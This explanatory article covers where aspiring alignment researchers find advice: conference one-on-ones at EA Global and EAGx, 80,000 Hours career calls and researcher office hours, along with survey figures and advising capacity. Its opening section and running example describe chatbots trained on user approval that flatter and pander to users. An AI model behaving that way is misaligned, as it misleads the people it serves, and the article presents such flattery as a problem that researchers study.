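# Conference one-on-ones, office hours and career advising for aspiring alignment researchers

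## What these conversations are and who offers them

People who want to do AI alignment research often start without a supervisor, team or employer in the field. Many of them instead seek a conversation of an hour or less with someone who knows the field better, at a conference, on a call with a career adviser or during a researcher's office hours.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Definitions vary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists still know little about what goals, if any, today's systems have. Flattery is a typical problem. A chatbot trained to give answers that users approve of can end up pandering to their opinions, and researchers look for ways to measure that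 tendency and train it away.

### Why newcomers look for outside judgement

A beginner can learn much of this alone, because code either runs or crashes and textbooks come with exercises. It is much harder to find out alone whether a research question is new or a result means what it seems to mean, and the answer may come only after months of work. A commenter under *Some advice on independent research* recalled setting out to do something entirely original without enough context to tell what was new or which parts would be difficult.

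Alignment has a further difficulty, because much of the work is meant for AI systems more capable than any that exist yet. *How do we know that good research is good* distinguishes observing directly that research served its purpose from agreeing, after argument, that it probably will. A test can settle whether a training method reduces flattery in one chatbot. For now, researchers have to rely on informed opinion about whether the method will matter for later systems, and a person working alone has little access to that.

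The usual remedy is a supervisor, but supervisors are scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that many technical research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a figure from its author's unpublished research. Even so, the review expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish such fellowships in 2026, and they too need senior people to guide them. MATS Research, which runs one of the best-known fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and also found that organisations have too few senior researchers to train juniors, so they hire people who need little supervision. To find them, they rely above all on having worked with a candidate or on the word of a trusted colleague who has. These findings are impressions from interviews, not counts, but they suggest that a half-hour conversation, though long enough for a researcher to point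 out a flaw in an experiment, is too short for that researcher to be able to vouch for the person who ran it.

### Three forms of conversation

A conference one-on-one is a scheduled meeting between two attendees. The main venues for alignment are EA Global and EAGx, the conferences of the effective altruism community, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. Local or regional teams organise the EAGx events. People apply to attend, and those the organisers admit browse the attendee list, send requests and agree on a time to meet, usually for about half an hour. Anyone who receives a request can decline it. The other person may be a researcher, a funder or another newcomer, and usually has no duty to give advice. *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, the home page of the resource site AISafety.com, advertised EAGxAmsterdam in December 2025 as a weekend for meeting researchers,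 funders and organisations. Usually the two people meet only once, unless they choose to stay in touch.

In an advising call, an adviser helps the newcomer choose and carry out a career plan. The newcomer normally fills in a form first, which takes about ten minutes at 80,000 Hours, the best-known service, according to its page *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*. 80,000 Hours turns some applicants away, while AI Safety Quest's volunteers offer short calls to people who are just getting interested in the field. Others select by background. Arkose's *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals* invited professors, doctoral students, and industry researchers and engineers to calls of 30 to 45 minutes, but that service has since stopped. Services usually offer one call, though a few mentoring schemes arrange a series.

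Office hours take their name from the university custom of a lecturer keeping a fixed hour free for any student who turns up. An alignment researcher does the same by announcing a time or publishing a booking link. Often there is no application, and whoever picks a free slot gets it. The researcher sets the length, commonly 15 minutes to an hour, and decides whether people may come back. The Moonshot Alignment Program's *Advisors* page comes close to this form, with booking links for several people, including a research assistant who looks for weaknesses in AI safety tests. Repeat visits matter more for research advice than for career advice, because someone who saw last month's result can tell whether this month's experiment fixes its flaws.

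### Research feedback and career advice

A software engineer might spend her evenings retraining a small, freely available language model on dialogues in which an assistant politely disagrees with its user. On 200 test questions, the share of flattering answers falls from 60% to 35%. She believes the training weakened the model's tendency to flatter, and she asks a researcher whether the experiment supports her claim.

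The researcher might answer that it does not yet. The user is wrong in every one of her test questions, so a model that had simply learned to contradict everybody would score just as well. She should add questions on which the user is right. She should also retrain a second copy of the model on unrelated dialogues, to see how much of the drop comes from retraining of any sort. This is research feedback, meaning a judgement on a particular question, method, result or draft, with reasons that she can act on, so general encouragement such as "Looks promising, keep going" would not qualify.

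The same engineer also wonders whether she should apply for a PhD. The answer depends on how long she can live on a stipend, whether she would move, who would hire her now, and whether she wants to choose her own problems. Her 200 test questions can't settle this. She needs career advice, which is help in choosing among roles, programmes, skills and next steps. Career advice also includes introductions. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising* page offers to put people in touch with experts and hiring managers.

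The questions advisers ask suggest how far apart the two can be. Sudhanshu Kasewa, an adviser at 80,000 Hours who has spoken with about 1,400 people, published a list of common ones in *Sudhanshu Kasewa's quick takes*. They cover the person's present job, default plan, recent applications, money, location and moral views. Research comes up once, in the "Hamming question", named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask colleagues what the important problems in their field were and why they were not working on them. It is a good question about what to study, but it does not address the engineer's experiment.

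Research feedback should come from someone who knows the method and, ideally, has read a page or two beforehand. Career advice depends more on having seen many people try to enter the field and knowing who is hiring. A career adviser may never have trained a model, and a researcher may know only the route they took into the profession.

Some questions need both kinds of knowledge. Suppose the engineer asks whether her project is worth three more months. The answer depends on whether the effect is likely to survive the extra checks and whether somebody has already published it, but also on her circumstances, such as her savings and the closing date of a fellowship she wants. A specialist might urge her to continue because the problem is interesting, even though she needs something finished by the closing date. Because a finished project looks good on an application, a career adviser might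 also urge her to continue, unable to tell that the result is about to fail those checks. She would do well to ask both. *Career Advice for People Thinking about Starting an AI Safety Organization*, the listing for a now-inactive service for would-be founders, has a similar mixture of sample questions, including whether to get a master's degree or PhD first and whether the adviser could give feedback on the founder's idea.

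### What the AISafety.com directory lists

AISafety.com keeps a public directory of people and organisations that offer free calls. Robertson and Elverlin announced it in *14+ AI Safety Advisors You Can Speak to* (January 2025), explaining that many people who want to work on AI safety do not know such calls exist. Anyone in the field can ask to be listed by setting up a booking link and filling in a form. Visitors can review advisers, and the maintainers use the reviews when deciding whom to list and in what order.

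Lists like this become outdated quickly. Robertson has acknowledged the problem and said the site's upkeep was largely ad hoc until recently. Maintainers do make corrections. When Probably Good, a general career advising service, announced that its calls had resumed, a maintainer replied that the service's entry was up to date again.

*Advisors*, the directory page dated 16 March 2026, has 19 active entries and three inactive ones. Fifteen of the active entries carry the label "Career/contribution" and four the label "Other". Grouped by the people they serve or the help they give, they look like this:

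| For whom, or for what | Active entries |
|---|---|
| People deciding how to contribute | 80,000 Hours, AI Safety Quest, Probably Good, Collective Action for Existential Safety, Søren Elverlin, Upgradable |
| Professionals changing career | Successif, Safe AI Germany, High Impact Professionals, Impact Academy, Consultants for Impact |
| Students planning a thesis and a career | Effective Thesis |
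| People seeking UK government roles | Impactful Government Careers |
| People from under-represented backgrounds | Magnify Mentoring |
| Careers in reducing risks of extreme suffering | Center on Long-Term Risk |
| Grants, tax and budgeting ("Other") | Pip Foweraker |
| Law and policy for technical researchers ("Other") | Katalina Hernandez |
| Teamwork and personal effectiveness ("Other") | Sync Coaching |
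| Mathematics, coding and alignment research ("Other") | Gurkenglas |

Only the last entry, an individual who goes by Gurkenglas, explicitly offers advice on alignment research. Effective Thesis could arguably count as a second, because it has the career label but also helps students strengthen their research's "theory of change", the account of how the work would lead to some benefit.

A second copy of *Advisors* has the same date and 21 active entries. The additions are Gergő Gáspár, who gives career advice, and a monthly call at which Alignment Ecosystem Development matches volunteers with projects. Neither involves research feedback, so the proportion hardly changes whichever copy is more recent.

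The imbalance is real, but the count measures it only roughly. A single adviser counts as one entry, and so does 80,000 Hours, which says it has helped over 5,000 people, so the tilt towards careers is probably steeper when measured in calls. But the count may also overstate the tilt, because the maintainers set out to list calls that help people contribute to AI safety, which favours career advisers. Many conversations are also missing from the directory, including those with the Moonshot advisers and with researchers who accept meeting requests at a conference.

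Informal offers are even harder to count. *Learnings from a viral LinkedIn post* describes calls that one person held after a post spread widely, many of which turned into introductions to the whole field. A commenter on the directory's announcement offered to talk with anyone from Australia or New Zealand, and Bryce Robertson replied that he would arrange a listing. Most such offers never reach a directory maintainer, and newcomers hear of them only by knowing the right person or reading the right thread.

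### Why satisfied participants are weak evidence

In Robertson and Elverlin's announcement, Robertson credits a call with 80,000 Hours as a large part of the reason for his current role. He may well be right, but nobody can observe what would have happened to him without the call. A conversation's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened after it and what would have happened without it, and a participant can only guess at that difference.

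People who had a call and people who did not differ from the start, which makes it hard to measure the effect of a call by comparing them. Applicants are already thinking of changing jobs, and a service that picks the most promising ones ends up with a group that would have done better than average anyway. If more of the people who had a call work in AI safety a year later, selection could account for some or all of the gap.

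Surveys also have the problem of non-response. Suppose 100 people have a call, 40 answer the follow-up survey, and 30 of those rate the call useful. The service can truthfully report that 75% of respondents found it useful. Among all 100 participants, the share could be as low as 30%, if none of the non-respondents found the call useful, or as high as 90%, if they all did. People who benefited from a call may be more likely to respond, which would raise the reported figure. Small samples add further uncertainty. *Learning by Collaborating in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a research mentoring pilot in which 12 of 15 surveyed fellows planned to continue their work, but cautions that the sample is small and self-selected and that the survey does not establish causal effects.

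Even if all participants respond honestly, they may be poor judges of what a service did for them. In *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox compared participants' own verdicts on a US job training programme with experimental estimates of its impact, and found the two unrelated. The verdicts were correlated with how much service people had received, how well they were doing afterwards, and how much their situation had improved since before the programme. People seem to have reasoned sensibly from what they could see. Someone who has a better job after a course will tend to credit the course, even if they would have found that job anyway.

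Job training is a much bigger intervention than a half-hour call, so the finding may not fully apply to calls. But people who have had a call must also guess how their year would have gone without it. Services still ask for this guess because a full evaluation is expensive. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox note in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* that managers of training programmes often cannot afford one and rely on participants' survey answers instead.

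## One-on-ones at EA Global and EAGx conferences

An EA Global or EAGx conference lasts two or three days and brings together several hundred to well over a thousand people. Experienced attendees often tell newcomers to spend most of the weekend in one-on-ones rather than at talks and workshops, since many of the talks go up on YouTube afterwards. The conferences cover everything the effective altruism movement works on, including global poverty and animal welfare, so a newcomer to alignment has to get in and then find the attendees who know about AI.

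### Getting a place

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?* sets out the admission criteria. The Centre runs EA Global itself and looks mainly for people who know the movement's core ideas well and already act on them, for example when choosing a thesis topic or applying for jobs. EAGx organisers set a lower bar. They look for people from the region who know the core ideas, roughly to the level of a free online introductory course, and are working out what to do next. Attendees at both must be at least 18.

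These criteria could put off someone who cares about alignment but has had little to do with effective altruism. The Centre sometimes admits such people if their work or studies would make them useful to other attendees, and it does not reject applicants for disagreeing with it or expect a polished plan. It thinks some of the strongest applications come from people too early in their careers to have done much who explain their motives and doubts clearly. In *David Solar's quick takes*, Solar, an EA Global organiser, writes that the bar is lower than people often assume and encourages anyone seriously exploring a high-impact problem to apply. Organisers naturally want more applications, but the form takes little effort to fill in, and the Centre accepts bullet points.

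The Centre planned three EA Global conferences for 2026, in San Francisco in February, in London in May and on the US East Coast in October or November. According to the call for applications to EA Global 2026, one successful application covered all three. The Centre usually replies within ten working days, and the organisers of EAGxOxford, held on 25–27 September 2026, aimed to do the same. Rejected applicants rarely learn why. They can't reapply for the same event, but they can apply for the next one. Solar has announced 2027 conferences in San Francisco on 19–21 March and in London on 28–30 May.

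The London conference is the largest. It drew 1,596 people in 2025, a record at the time according to *A reflection on EA Global London 2025*. By early May 2026, the next London conference already had more applications than the 2025 one, and Solar expected it to be bigger. He expected over 1,000 people in San Francisco.

A standard EA Global ticket costs $500. Students and people looking for work can request a free one on the application form, and the Centre offers reduced prices to others who need them. Most EAGx events have a free option. *EAGxOxford 2026 applications open* suggested a donation of £95, or £30 for students and people in financial hardship, and asked those who could not afford it to give nothing.

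Travel and a hotel can easily cost more than the ticket. Asking for travel support does not hurt an application, but the money is limited and the Centre for Effective Altruism warns people not to make plans that depend on it. The Oxford organisers offered support only to attendees from the UK and Ireland. For EAGxCDMX, the 2026 event in Mexico City, attendees had to claim their expenses with receipts after the conference, so they had to pay up front. According to a reply under *EA Global admissions bar*, 216 people cancelled their tickets in one earlier year because they could not afford to attend, about 30% of all cancellations. That figure leaves out anyone who never applied because of the cost.

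### Arranging and holding a meeting

Attendees get access to Swapcard, the conference app, one to two weeks before the event. Each person writes a profile covering what they do, what they would like to discuss and what help they can offer. Attendees also use the app to request meetings, proposing a time and place for each.

The software engineer who retrained a chatbot to flatter its users less would start by searching for people who study flattery or test language models. In their 2022 guide to these meetings, Kuhan and AW advise opening a request with a short introduction and a reason the conversation might be worthwhile for both people. She could give her main result, say that she doubts her comparison is sound and offer a one-page summary. A researcher could then judge whether they are the right person to ask, which would be hard to do from a request to "chat about AI safety".

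Many meeting requests get no answer. One attendee complained to the organisers that at least a dozen of their requests had gone unanswered. This can waste a slot, because the sender holds the time open until it is too late to offer it to someone else. Often the other person is just busy, and Kuhan and AW find that people who forgot to reply appreciate a reminder.

The meeting takes about 25 minutes, since both people usually have to get to another one. Suppose the engineer spends five minutes on introductions and ten explaining her experiment. That leaves ten minutes for the researcher to find the flaw and suggest a remedy. If the researcher has read her page beforehand, she can skip most of the explanation. For this reason, Kuhan and AW recommend sending questions and background in advance. They also recommend starting the meeting by agreeing on what would make it useful, and spending the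 first minute thinking about what to ask if neither person has prepared.

Afterwards, each person sends whatever they promised, such as a paper or an introduction. Notes help, because someone with 20 meetings in a weekend will not remember who recommended what. Kuhan and AW also urge people to turn vague intentions into plans with dates. For example, someone who wants to think more about their career could commit to finishing a particular guide by next weekend and telling the other person when it is done. For research, the most useful follow-up is probably the corrected result. The engineer who runs the missing comparison and sends the researcher three sentences about it a month later has a natural reason to ask for a second conversation.

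Opinions differ on how many meetings to book. Kuhan and AW suggest three to eight hours a day for people who are unsure, which is six to sixteen half-hour slots. They expect the best one-on-one to have more than 100 times the impact of the median one, so they recommend searching for the rare exceptional meeting and not worrying about a few dull ones. The figure is a guess, but if it is roughly right, most of a conference's value comes from one or two conversations that nobody can pick out in advance, and someone who has only four meetings could easily miss them.

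A commenter on their guide would rather spend two hours with a group of four people who have something in common than hold four separate half-hour meetings. In a group, nobody has to repeat the same background, and everyone sees how the others respond to one another. Groups are also useful for research feedback, because two specialists at the same table can disagree about whether an experiment works, and its author can hear why. Another commenter left gaps in the schedule because some of the best conversations had happened by chance over a snack.

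### What organisers and surveys have measured

The Centre has long judged its events by the number of new connections people make, meaning people an attendee would feel comfortable asking for a favour. After a conference, it asks attendees how many connections they made, averages the answers and multiplies by attendance. This fairly demanding definition suits newcomers' needs, because many people interested in effective altruism know nobody they could ask. When the 2019 EA Survey asked respondents how many such people they had in the community, the most common answer was none.

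But the measure counts a fellow beginner the same as a senior researcher, and it doesn't show whether anyone ever asks for the favour. It also rises with attendance, even if each person gets no more out of the event. The organisers ask how likely attendees are to recommend the conference, and London 2025 scored better than any earlier EA Global, but that rating covers the whole weekend, including the talks and the food.

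In the 2024 EA Survey, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked people involved in effective altruism what had most helped their ability to have an impact over the previous 12 months. Respondents could tick as many options as they liked. Of those who ticked at least one, 22.9% named EA Global or EAGx, compared with 42.3% for personal contact with people in the movement and 34.1% for all of 80,000 Hours' work combined. The categories overlap, because a respondent who had a good one-on-one at a conference could reasonably have ticked "personal contact", "EA Global" or both.

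Respondents also reported where they had made an interesting and valuable new personal connection in the past year. EA Global and EAGx came first at 31.6%, just ahead of introductions through an existing personal connection (30.8%) and local groups (28.2%). Another 30.6% chose "none of these options".

The answers depended heavily on how engaged respondents were. Rethink Priorities counted respondents as highly engaged if they placed themselves in the top two of five levels.

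| Option chosen | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| **Helped their ability to have an impact** | | |
| Personal contact | 60.9% | 17.9% |
| EA Global | 23.6% | 2.2% |
| EAGx | 19.7% | 4.5% |
| 80,000 Hours one-on-ones | 6.8% | 2.6% |
| **Led to a valuable new connection** | | |
| EA Global | 33.9% | 1.7% |
| EAGx | 29.7% | 5.2% |
| None of the options | 12.6% | 54.5% |

Together, the two kinds of conference helped 35.7% of the highly engaged. Some of the gap between the columns comes from how the engagement levels are defined. The description of the second-highest level lists attending an EA Global conference as an example, so conference-goers were more likely to count as highly engaged in the first place. It also lists applying for career coaching, which affects the 80,000 Hours row in the same way.

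The table doesn't show whether a conference does more for people than a call with an 80,000 Hours adviser, because its percentages are shares of all respondents, including those who had never used the service. A popular service can therefore score well even if it helps few of its users. Out of 1,000 highly engaged respondents, about 357 would have named the conferences and 68 the calls. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 700 of them had been to a conference that year and 100 had had a call. Then 51% of conference-goers and 68% of callers would have found the experience important, and the calls would rank higher. Ranking the two properly would require the real user numbers. A conference also takes up a weekend and may include 20 meetings, whereas a call is a single conversation.

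EA Global's share has fallen on both questions since 2022. On the question about impact, respondents in 2022 could choose at most three options, so Rethink Priorities compared each option's share of all selections instead of the share of respondents who chose it. By that measure, EA Global fell from 6.7% to 5.3% and 80,000 Hours one-on-ones from 2.5% to 1.8%. Both falls are small, and letting people select more options may have changed which ones they chose. The drop is clearer on the question about connections, where EA Global fell from 26.2% to 20.1% of respondents and EAGx from 24% to 19.2%, while "none of these options" rose from 19% to 30.6%.

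The conferences may now produce fewer connections, but the share of respondents naming local groups fell by even more, from 35.7% to 28.2%, which suggests a cause that is not specific to conferences. A change in who answered the survey could explain both declines. More than half of the less engaged respondents chose "none", against about one in eight of the highly engaged, so a larger share of less engaged respondents would lower the figures for every other option. People who joined the movement recently were also less likely than longer-standing members to name EA Global, though not EAGx, which fits the Centre's advice that newcomers should start with EAGx.

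All these figures describe effective altruists in general, including donors and people who work on global health, and aspiring alignment researchers may be quite different. The movement has no membership list, so an ordinary response rate can't be calculated, and Rethink Priorities cautions that its respondents may not represent the whole community. The figures also don't compare attendees with similar people who stayed at home. The Centre might be able to use its records to make that comparison, either by following the careers of applicants who only just got in and those who only just missed out, or by looking at people who were accepted but cancelled because of the cost. Those who cancelled would be poorer on average than attendees, but had met the same standard for admission.

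### What newcomers talk about

Three people have published accounts of what newcomers ask and what they are told. These accounts give a better idea of whether people spent their half-hour one-on-ones on research or on careers, which surveys of whole conferences can't show.

*Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* (Madeleine L, 2026) summarises career advice and some general advice on learning, mostly from one-on-ones at EAGxOxford in September, and treats it as possibilities to test. Someone called Florian gave the short answer to the first question, how to get into AI safety research: "Do things. Ideally with other people." Working with others helps beginners revise their views quickly, but only if they have already formed some. Madeleine L left every meeting with a sense of having learned something or changed an opinion at least slightly. Hearing a familiar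 idea from someone else was also useful, because it prompted Madeleine L to reconsider how much weight to give it.

The second account, *So you want to work on technical AI safety* (2024), gives the more experienced person's side. It is by gw, who leads a research team at Timaeus, a small AI safety organisation. After two EAGx events and one EA Global, gw had found that the vast majority of one-on-ones with junior people covered the same few questions, and wrote down the answers. Most concern skills and jobs. gw advises applicants to practise coding puzzles until they can reliably solve medium-difficulty ones in under half an hour, because employers test for that even though the job rarely requires it. Only studying for three to six months is usually inefficient, in gw's view, since people who start a small project right away find out what they need to learn and have something to show an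 employer. gw gives no general answer on whether to do a PhD, because it depends too much on the person.

The post also says researchers should be able to explain how today's experiment serves the project and how the project serves a larger aim. They should look for quick ways to rule out a bad idea before working on it for weeks, and keep a log detailed enough that a graph still makes sense months later. This is sensible advice, but the engineer could follow all of it and still miss the flaw in her test questions, so she needs someone else to look at them.

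The third account summarises private conversations with more than 20 researchers about moving into theoretical alignment work, which uses mathematics or philosophy more than experiments. The conversations took place over several months rather than at one conference, but covered much the same questions. Nearly all the researchers agreed that beginners should read widely in existing research programmes, publish their thoughts early and apply for many positions. They thought a mathematician could pick up machine learning along the way, whereas people without a mathematical background often struggled to learn the mathematics. They also said that research skills are hard to acquire without feedback from a mentor, which is a good argument for research feedback, although the account doesn't include an example of it.

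The researchers disagreed sharply on other matters. Some recommended starting independent research straight after a first degree, while others thought this was too early for most people. Some wanted beginners to start from a senior researcher's view of the problem. Others, who were more pessimistic about existing approaches, wanted beginners to form their own view, hoping that one of them would find something new. A newcomer who asked only one researcher either question at a conference would get a confident answer and might never learn that another researcher would say the opposite.

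The published advice is overwhelmingly about careers or about research in general. Neither gw's post nor the digest of 20 conversations includes feedback on a particular experiment or proof. This is partly because people choose to publish advice that interests many readers, such as whether to do a PhD, and a comment that fixes one researcher's experiment interests few others. Researchers may also not want to describe unfinished work in public. Detailed research feedback could therefore be fairly common at conferences but rarely appear in notes like these.

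Other evidence also suggests that one-on-ones tend to be about careers, though. The Oxford organisers write in *EAGxOxford 2026 applications open* that many attendees use the meetings to get feedback on their plans and to find funders, collaborators, mentors or future hires. Kuhan and AW recommend six questions to ask in a meeting, about topics such as the other person's plans, obstacles and need for funding, and none is about a piece of research. gw also reports what the meetings were about, not just the parts that seemed worth publishing. gw's account is only one person's experience, and someone at an organisation that hires researchers will attract people looking for jobs. Even so, a newcomer who wants research feedback should probably assume that the conversation will drift towards careers unless they bring some research to discuss.

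Both gw and the digest suggest how to do that. In *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, gw recommends choosing a small open problem close to a particular researcher's interests, working on it, and then writing to the researcher to discuss the results. gw thinks this alone puts someone well ahead of the average job applicant, and at worst they still have a finished project. The digest similarly recommends that theorists read a researcher's work, briefly explain how they understand it and say how they could help. Some researchers respond by offering an hour of mentoring a week. An introduction at a conference can thus lead to something much closer to supervision.

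### Meetings that go badly

Most one-on-ones seem to go well, or at least do no harm. But a member of the Centre's community health team, which deals with problems between people in the movement, noticed a slight rise in complaints and went through two years of feedback forms. One attendee described a condescending mentor who looked at her phone while the attendee was speaking. Others met people who seemed bored, or who pressed them to change their plans instead of giving them information. Another received criticism that was mostly useful, but so harsh that they needed half an hour to recover. Complaints cluster towards the end of the weekend, when people are tired.

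The forms can't show how often this happens. The staff member quoted only people who had agreed to it, and acknowledged hearing far more about bad meetings than about declined requests. One suggestion is that researchers who lose patience with beginners decline requests rather than sit through meetings resentfully. Those who are exhausted can say so, postpone or send some reading instead. The staff member thinks ten meetings while slightly tired are better than six while fresh, because more people get advice, but that six are better if the extra four would make the adviser harsh.

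Pushiness is harder to avoid because the adviser usually means well. A researcher may be right that a fellowship would be quicker than a year-long master's degree, but may not know about the person's sick parent or visa. The recommended remedy is to ask more questions than seem necessary before giving advice, and to accept that people often need time to change their minds. Advisers should still criticize honestly. If the researcher praises the engineer's experiment to be kind, the engineer may spend three more months on it and learn of its flaw only when a funder rejects her application.

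Repeated questions waste time on both sides. If twenty people each ask the same researcher whether to do a PhD, none of them gets to the question that only this researcher could answer. The digest of conversations with theorists advises against asking busy researchers for general advice that almost anyone in the field could give. A newcomer can read gw's post on the way to the conference, ask someone less busy any remaining general questions, and use the meeting with the specialist to discuss the experiment.

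Reading beforehand also helps beginners challenge experienced people in AI safety, who have strong opinions and have often defended them dozens of times. *So you want to work on technical AI safety* points out that these people will have a ready reply to any objection a beginner thinks of on the spot, and that the objection will sound naive whether or not it is right. So gw recommends starting out sceptical of everyone, however convincing they sound. Kuhan and AW suggest talking to people with opposing views, which a conference makes unusually easy. If one researcher tells the engineer that work on flattery is a distraction from more serious dangers, she can search Swapcard over lunch for someone who has spent two years on it and ask what the first researcher got wrong.

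## Career advising at 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit named after the rough number of hours in a working life. Its advisers talk to people about their careers as their job, whereas researchers who accept meetings at conferences do so alongside other work. The organisation also runs a website, a podcast, a job board and a service that finds candidates for employers. Donors pay for the advising, so calls are free, but most applicants don't get one. In 2024, 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications and held 1,317 calls.

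### From the form to the follow-up

If the engineer with the flattery experiment applies, she names on the form the problems she considers most pressing and outlines the careers she has in mind. A couple of paragraphs are enough, and she doesn't need a finished plan. 80,000 Hours looks for people who make social impact one of their main career goals, think about it analytically and could do well in a challenging job. They should also know the basic ideas in its career guide and want to work on the problems on its list, especially AI. It is much more likely to accept people who have already read or listened to some of the material it recommends.

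Software does part of the selection. 80,000 Hours based the criteria on more than 20,000 applications that staff had reviewed by hand and more than 6,000 calls. When the organisation is highly confident that staff would make the same decision as the software, that decision can take effect without anyone reading the application. In many cases staff still review it, and applicants can email to ask for another look. A system like this can reproduce past mistakes. If staff used to underrate self-taught programmers, software modelled on their choices would too, and comparing its decisions with theirs would not reveal the problem.

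The engineer normally hears back within about two weeks. If 80,000 Hours accepts her, she picks an adviser, books a video call and fills in a preparation document about what she means by positive impact, which problems she wants to work on and which careers attract her. Abigail Hoskin, then an adviser, wrote in a guide to the calls that people consistently called this document one of the most valuable parts of advising. It takes about an hour, and anyone can copy it and fill it in without applying, so some of the benefit that people credit to a call is available without an adviser.

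The call usually starts with the person's present situation and default path. With people early in their careers, advisers then set aside skills and experience to discuss what the world needs, before asking which of those needs the person could meet. Towards the end, they discuss immediate decisions and what the person should do in the next week, month, six months and year. Someone already committed to a problem, like the engineer, may instead discuss how her work is supposed to help. Advisers don't usually edit CVs, review cover letters or rehearse interviews. Hoskin explained that many other services do this, and that the aim is to help advisees help the world, which they may not do by beating another candidate to the same job.

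After the call, the adviser writes up notes, looks into questions that came up and introduces the engineer to suitable people if there are any. She can join an online group of former advisees and give 80,000 Hours permission to recommend her to employers. She can also email her adviser when a big decision comes up later. 80,000 Hours thinks a second call is most worthwhile when something has changed, for instance when someone has explored several options and is struggling to choose between the last few.

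### What an adviser adds to a website

80,000 Hours publishes most of its general advice, so a call has to offer something that articles can't, such as pointing out an option the person has missed. A software engineer may look up only PhDs and fellowships because those are the routes she has heard of. An adviser who hears about her experience can suggest engineering jobs on a safety team.

An adviser can also judge how general advice applies to one person, whereas an article about technical research has to address both the reader who should apply tomorrow and the reader who needs two more years of practice. For example, in *We're the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team* (2023), where Hoskin and other advisers answered public questions, one adviser suggested that two rejections are weak evidence about a candidate, but that after about ten without an interview, it makes sense to build skills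 in industry first. The adviser called the number somewhat arbitrary.

Advisers can get these judgements wrong. One admitted in the same discussion to having been too optimistic about how easily people could get technical AI safety jobs, until a colleague pointed out the mistake. Advisers also disagree about taking time off to study independently. Some favoured it, while another thought it left people isolated and preferred a PhD or a job. The advice the engineer gets on whether to quit and study could therefore depend on which adviser she speaks to.

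Advisers can also introduce people to researchers, and those introductions are harder to find online. Zac Kenton was doing a PhD in theoretical physics when he read the 80,000 Hours career guide, joined the effective altruism community and decided to move into AI safety. He then worked as a data scientist and had an advising session. According to the notes to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours put him in touch with several AI safety researchers and helped him plan how to publish in machine learning and which jobs to apply for. He became a postdoctoral researcher in machine learning at Oxford, and later a research scientist at DeepMind. Kenton says the introductions helped him a lot in getting an internship at MILA, an AI research institute in Montreal.

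Software now does some of this work. In 2023, one adviser thought a chatbot wouldn't be worthwhile, because invented answers could damage the organisation's reputation and people could get similar help from ChatGPT. By the end of 2025, 80,000 Hours had launched a test version of its own, according to its *Half-year update*. Anyone can now upload a CV and get suggestions from the AI adviser without applying, which should help people spot options they have missed and plan next steps. It probably helps less with introductions, since a busy researcher may agree to meet a stranger partly because an adviser they know has spoken to that person.

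### What advisers can say about technical research

Of the four advisers now listed on the 80,000 Hours website, Sudhanshu Kasewa has the most technical background. He has been a research engineer at a startup and a PhD student in robotics, and has a degree in machine learning. The others are a former equity analyst who studied science in fiction, a lawyer who has worked on biosecurity and emerging technology, and a researcher who studied AI risks at a consultancy's think tank. An older version of the page also listed Daniel Dewey, who had been an independent alignment researcher.

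80,000 Hours' *Open position*, a 2026 job advert for advisers, sets a fairly high standard of subject knowledge. An adviser should be someone specialists in at least one area take seriously, and after a year should know two or three subareas well enough to challenge senior people working in them. The advert also says that advisees will often know their field better than the adviser.

This sort of knowledge can help the engineer work out which organisation's research agenda would suit her, which Hoskin gave as an example of the specific advice some advisers could offer. It may not help with her experiment. Kasewa might well notice the flaw in her test questions, but an adviser with a background in law or finance could easily miss it. 80,000 Hours doesn't offer to review research, though Hoskin doesn't list it among the things that rarely happen on calls. The engineer can choose her adviser,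 so she could pick Kasewa and mention the experiment, but she would probably do better to ask him who should read it.

### The turn towards AI

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. In early 2025 it narrowed its work further, announcing in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would concentrate more on artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The organisation thinks AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, and that people have a chance to influence how it goes before governments settle the laws and norms around it. The announcement originally referred to AGI by 2030, but 80,000 Hours changed the wording around January 2026, explaining that it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither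 period more than even odds.

The change affected advising less than it affected the podcast or the website, because advisers already prioritized people interested in AI. Applicants who mainly want to work on other problems can still get a call, but the bar for them is now higher. Advisers have also started contacting talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon. 80,000 Hours refers people seeking careers outside AI to Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers. It describes the strategy as a bet that might fail, and accepts that other problems will get less attention.

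All this should improve an aspiring alignment researcher's chances compared with those of someone who wants to work on, say, global health. It is less clear whether it improves them overall, because applications have grown so fast.

### Capacity and cost

The review of 2023 to mid-2025 contains five years of advising figures. 80,000 Hours doesn't publish an acceptance rate, but the number of calls per 100 applications is a rough estimate.

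| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications | Average usefulness rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 | 5.91 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 | 5.98 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 | 5.88 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 | 5.91 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 | 6.03 |

The true acceptance rate will differ somewhat, since some people have more than one call and someone who applies in December may not have a call until January. But the rate has clearly fallen, as applications rose more than tenfold in four years while calls rose less than fivefold. 80,000 Hours named staffing as the main obstacle to growth and reported that becoming more selective had cut the number of calls by about 20%, although it still expected to hold roughly 1,400 in 2025.

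According to the 2026 advert, advisers are expected to hold 10 to 12 calls a week each. Full-time staff get 25 days of holiday plus public holidays, of which England has eight, so they work about 45 weeks a year. That makes roughly 450 to 540 calls per adviser, before allowing for illness, training or team events. In 2023 the advisers put their own total at about 400.

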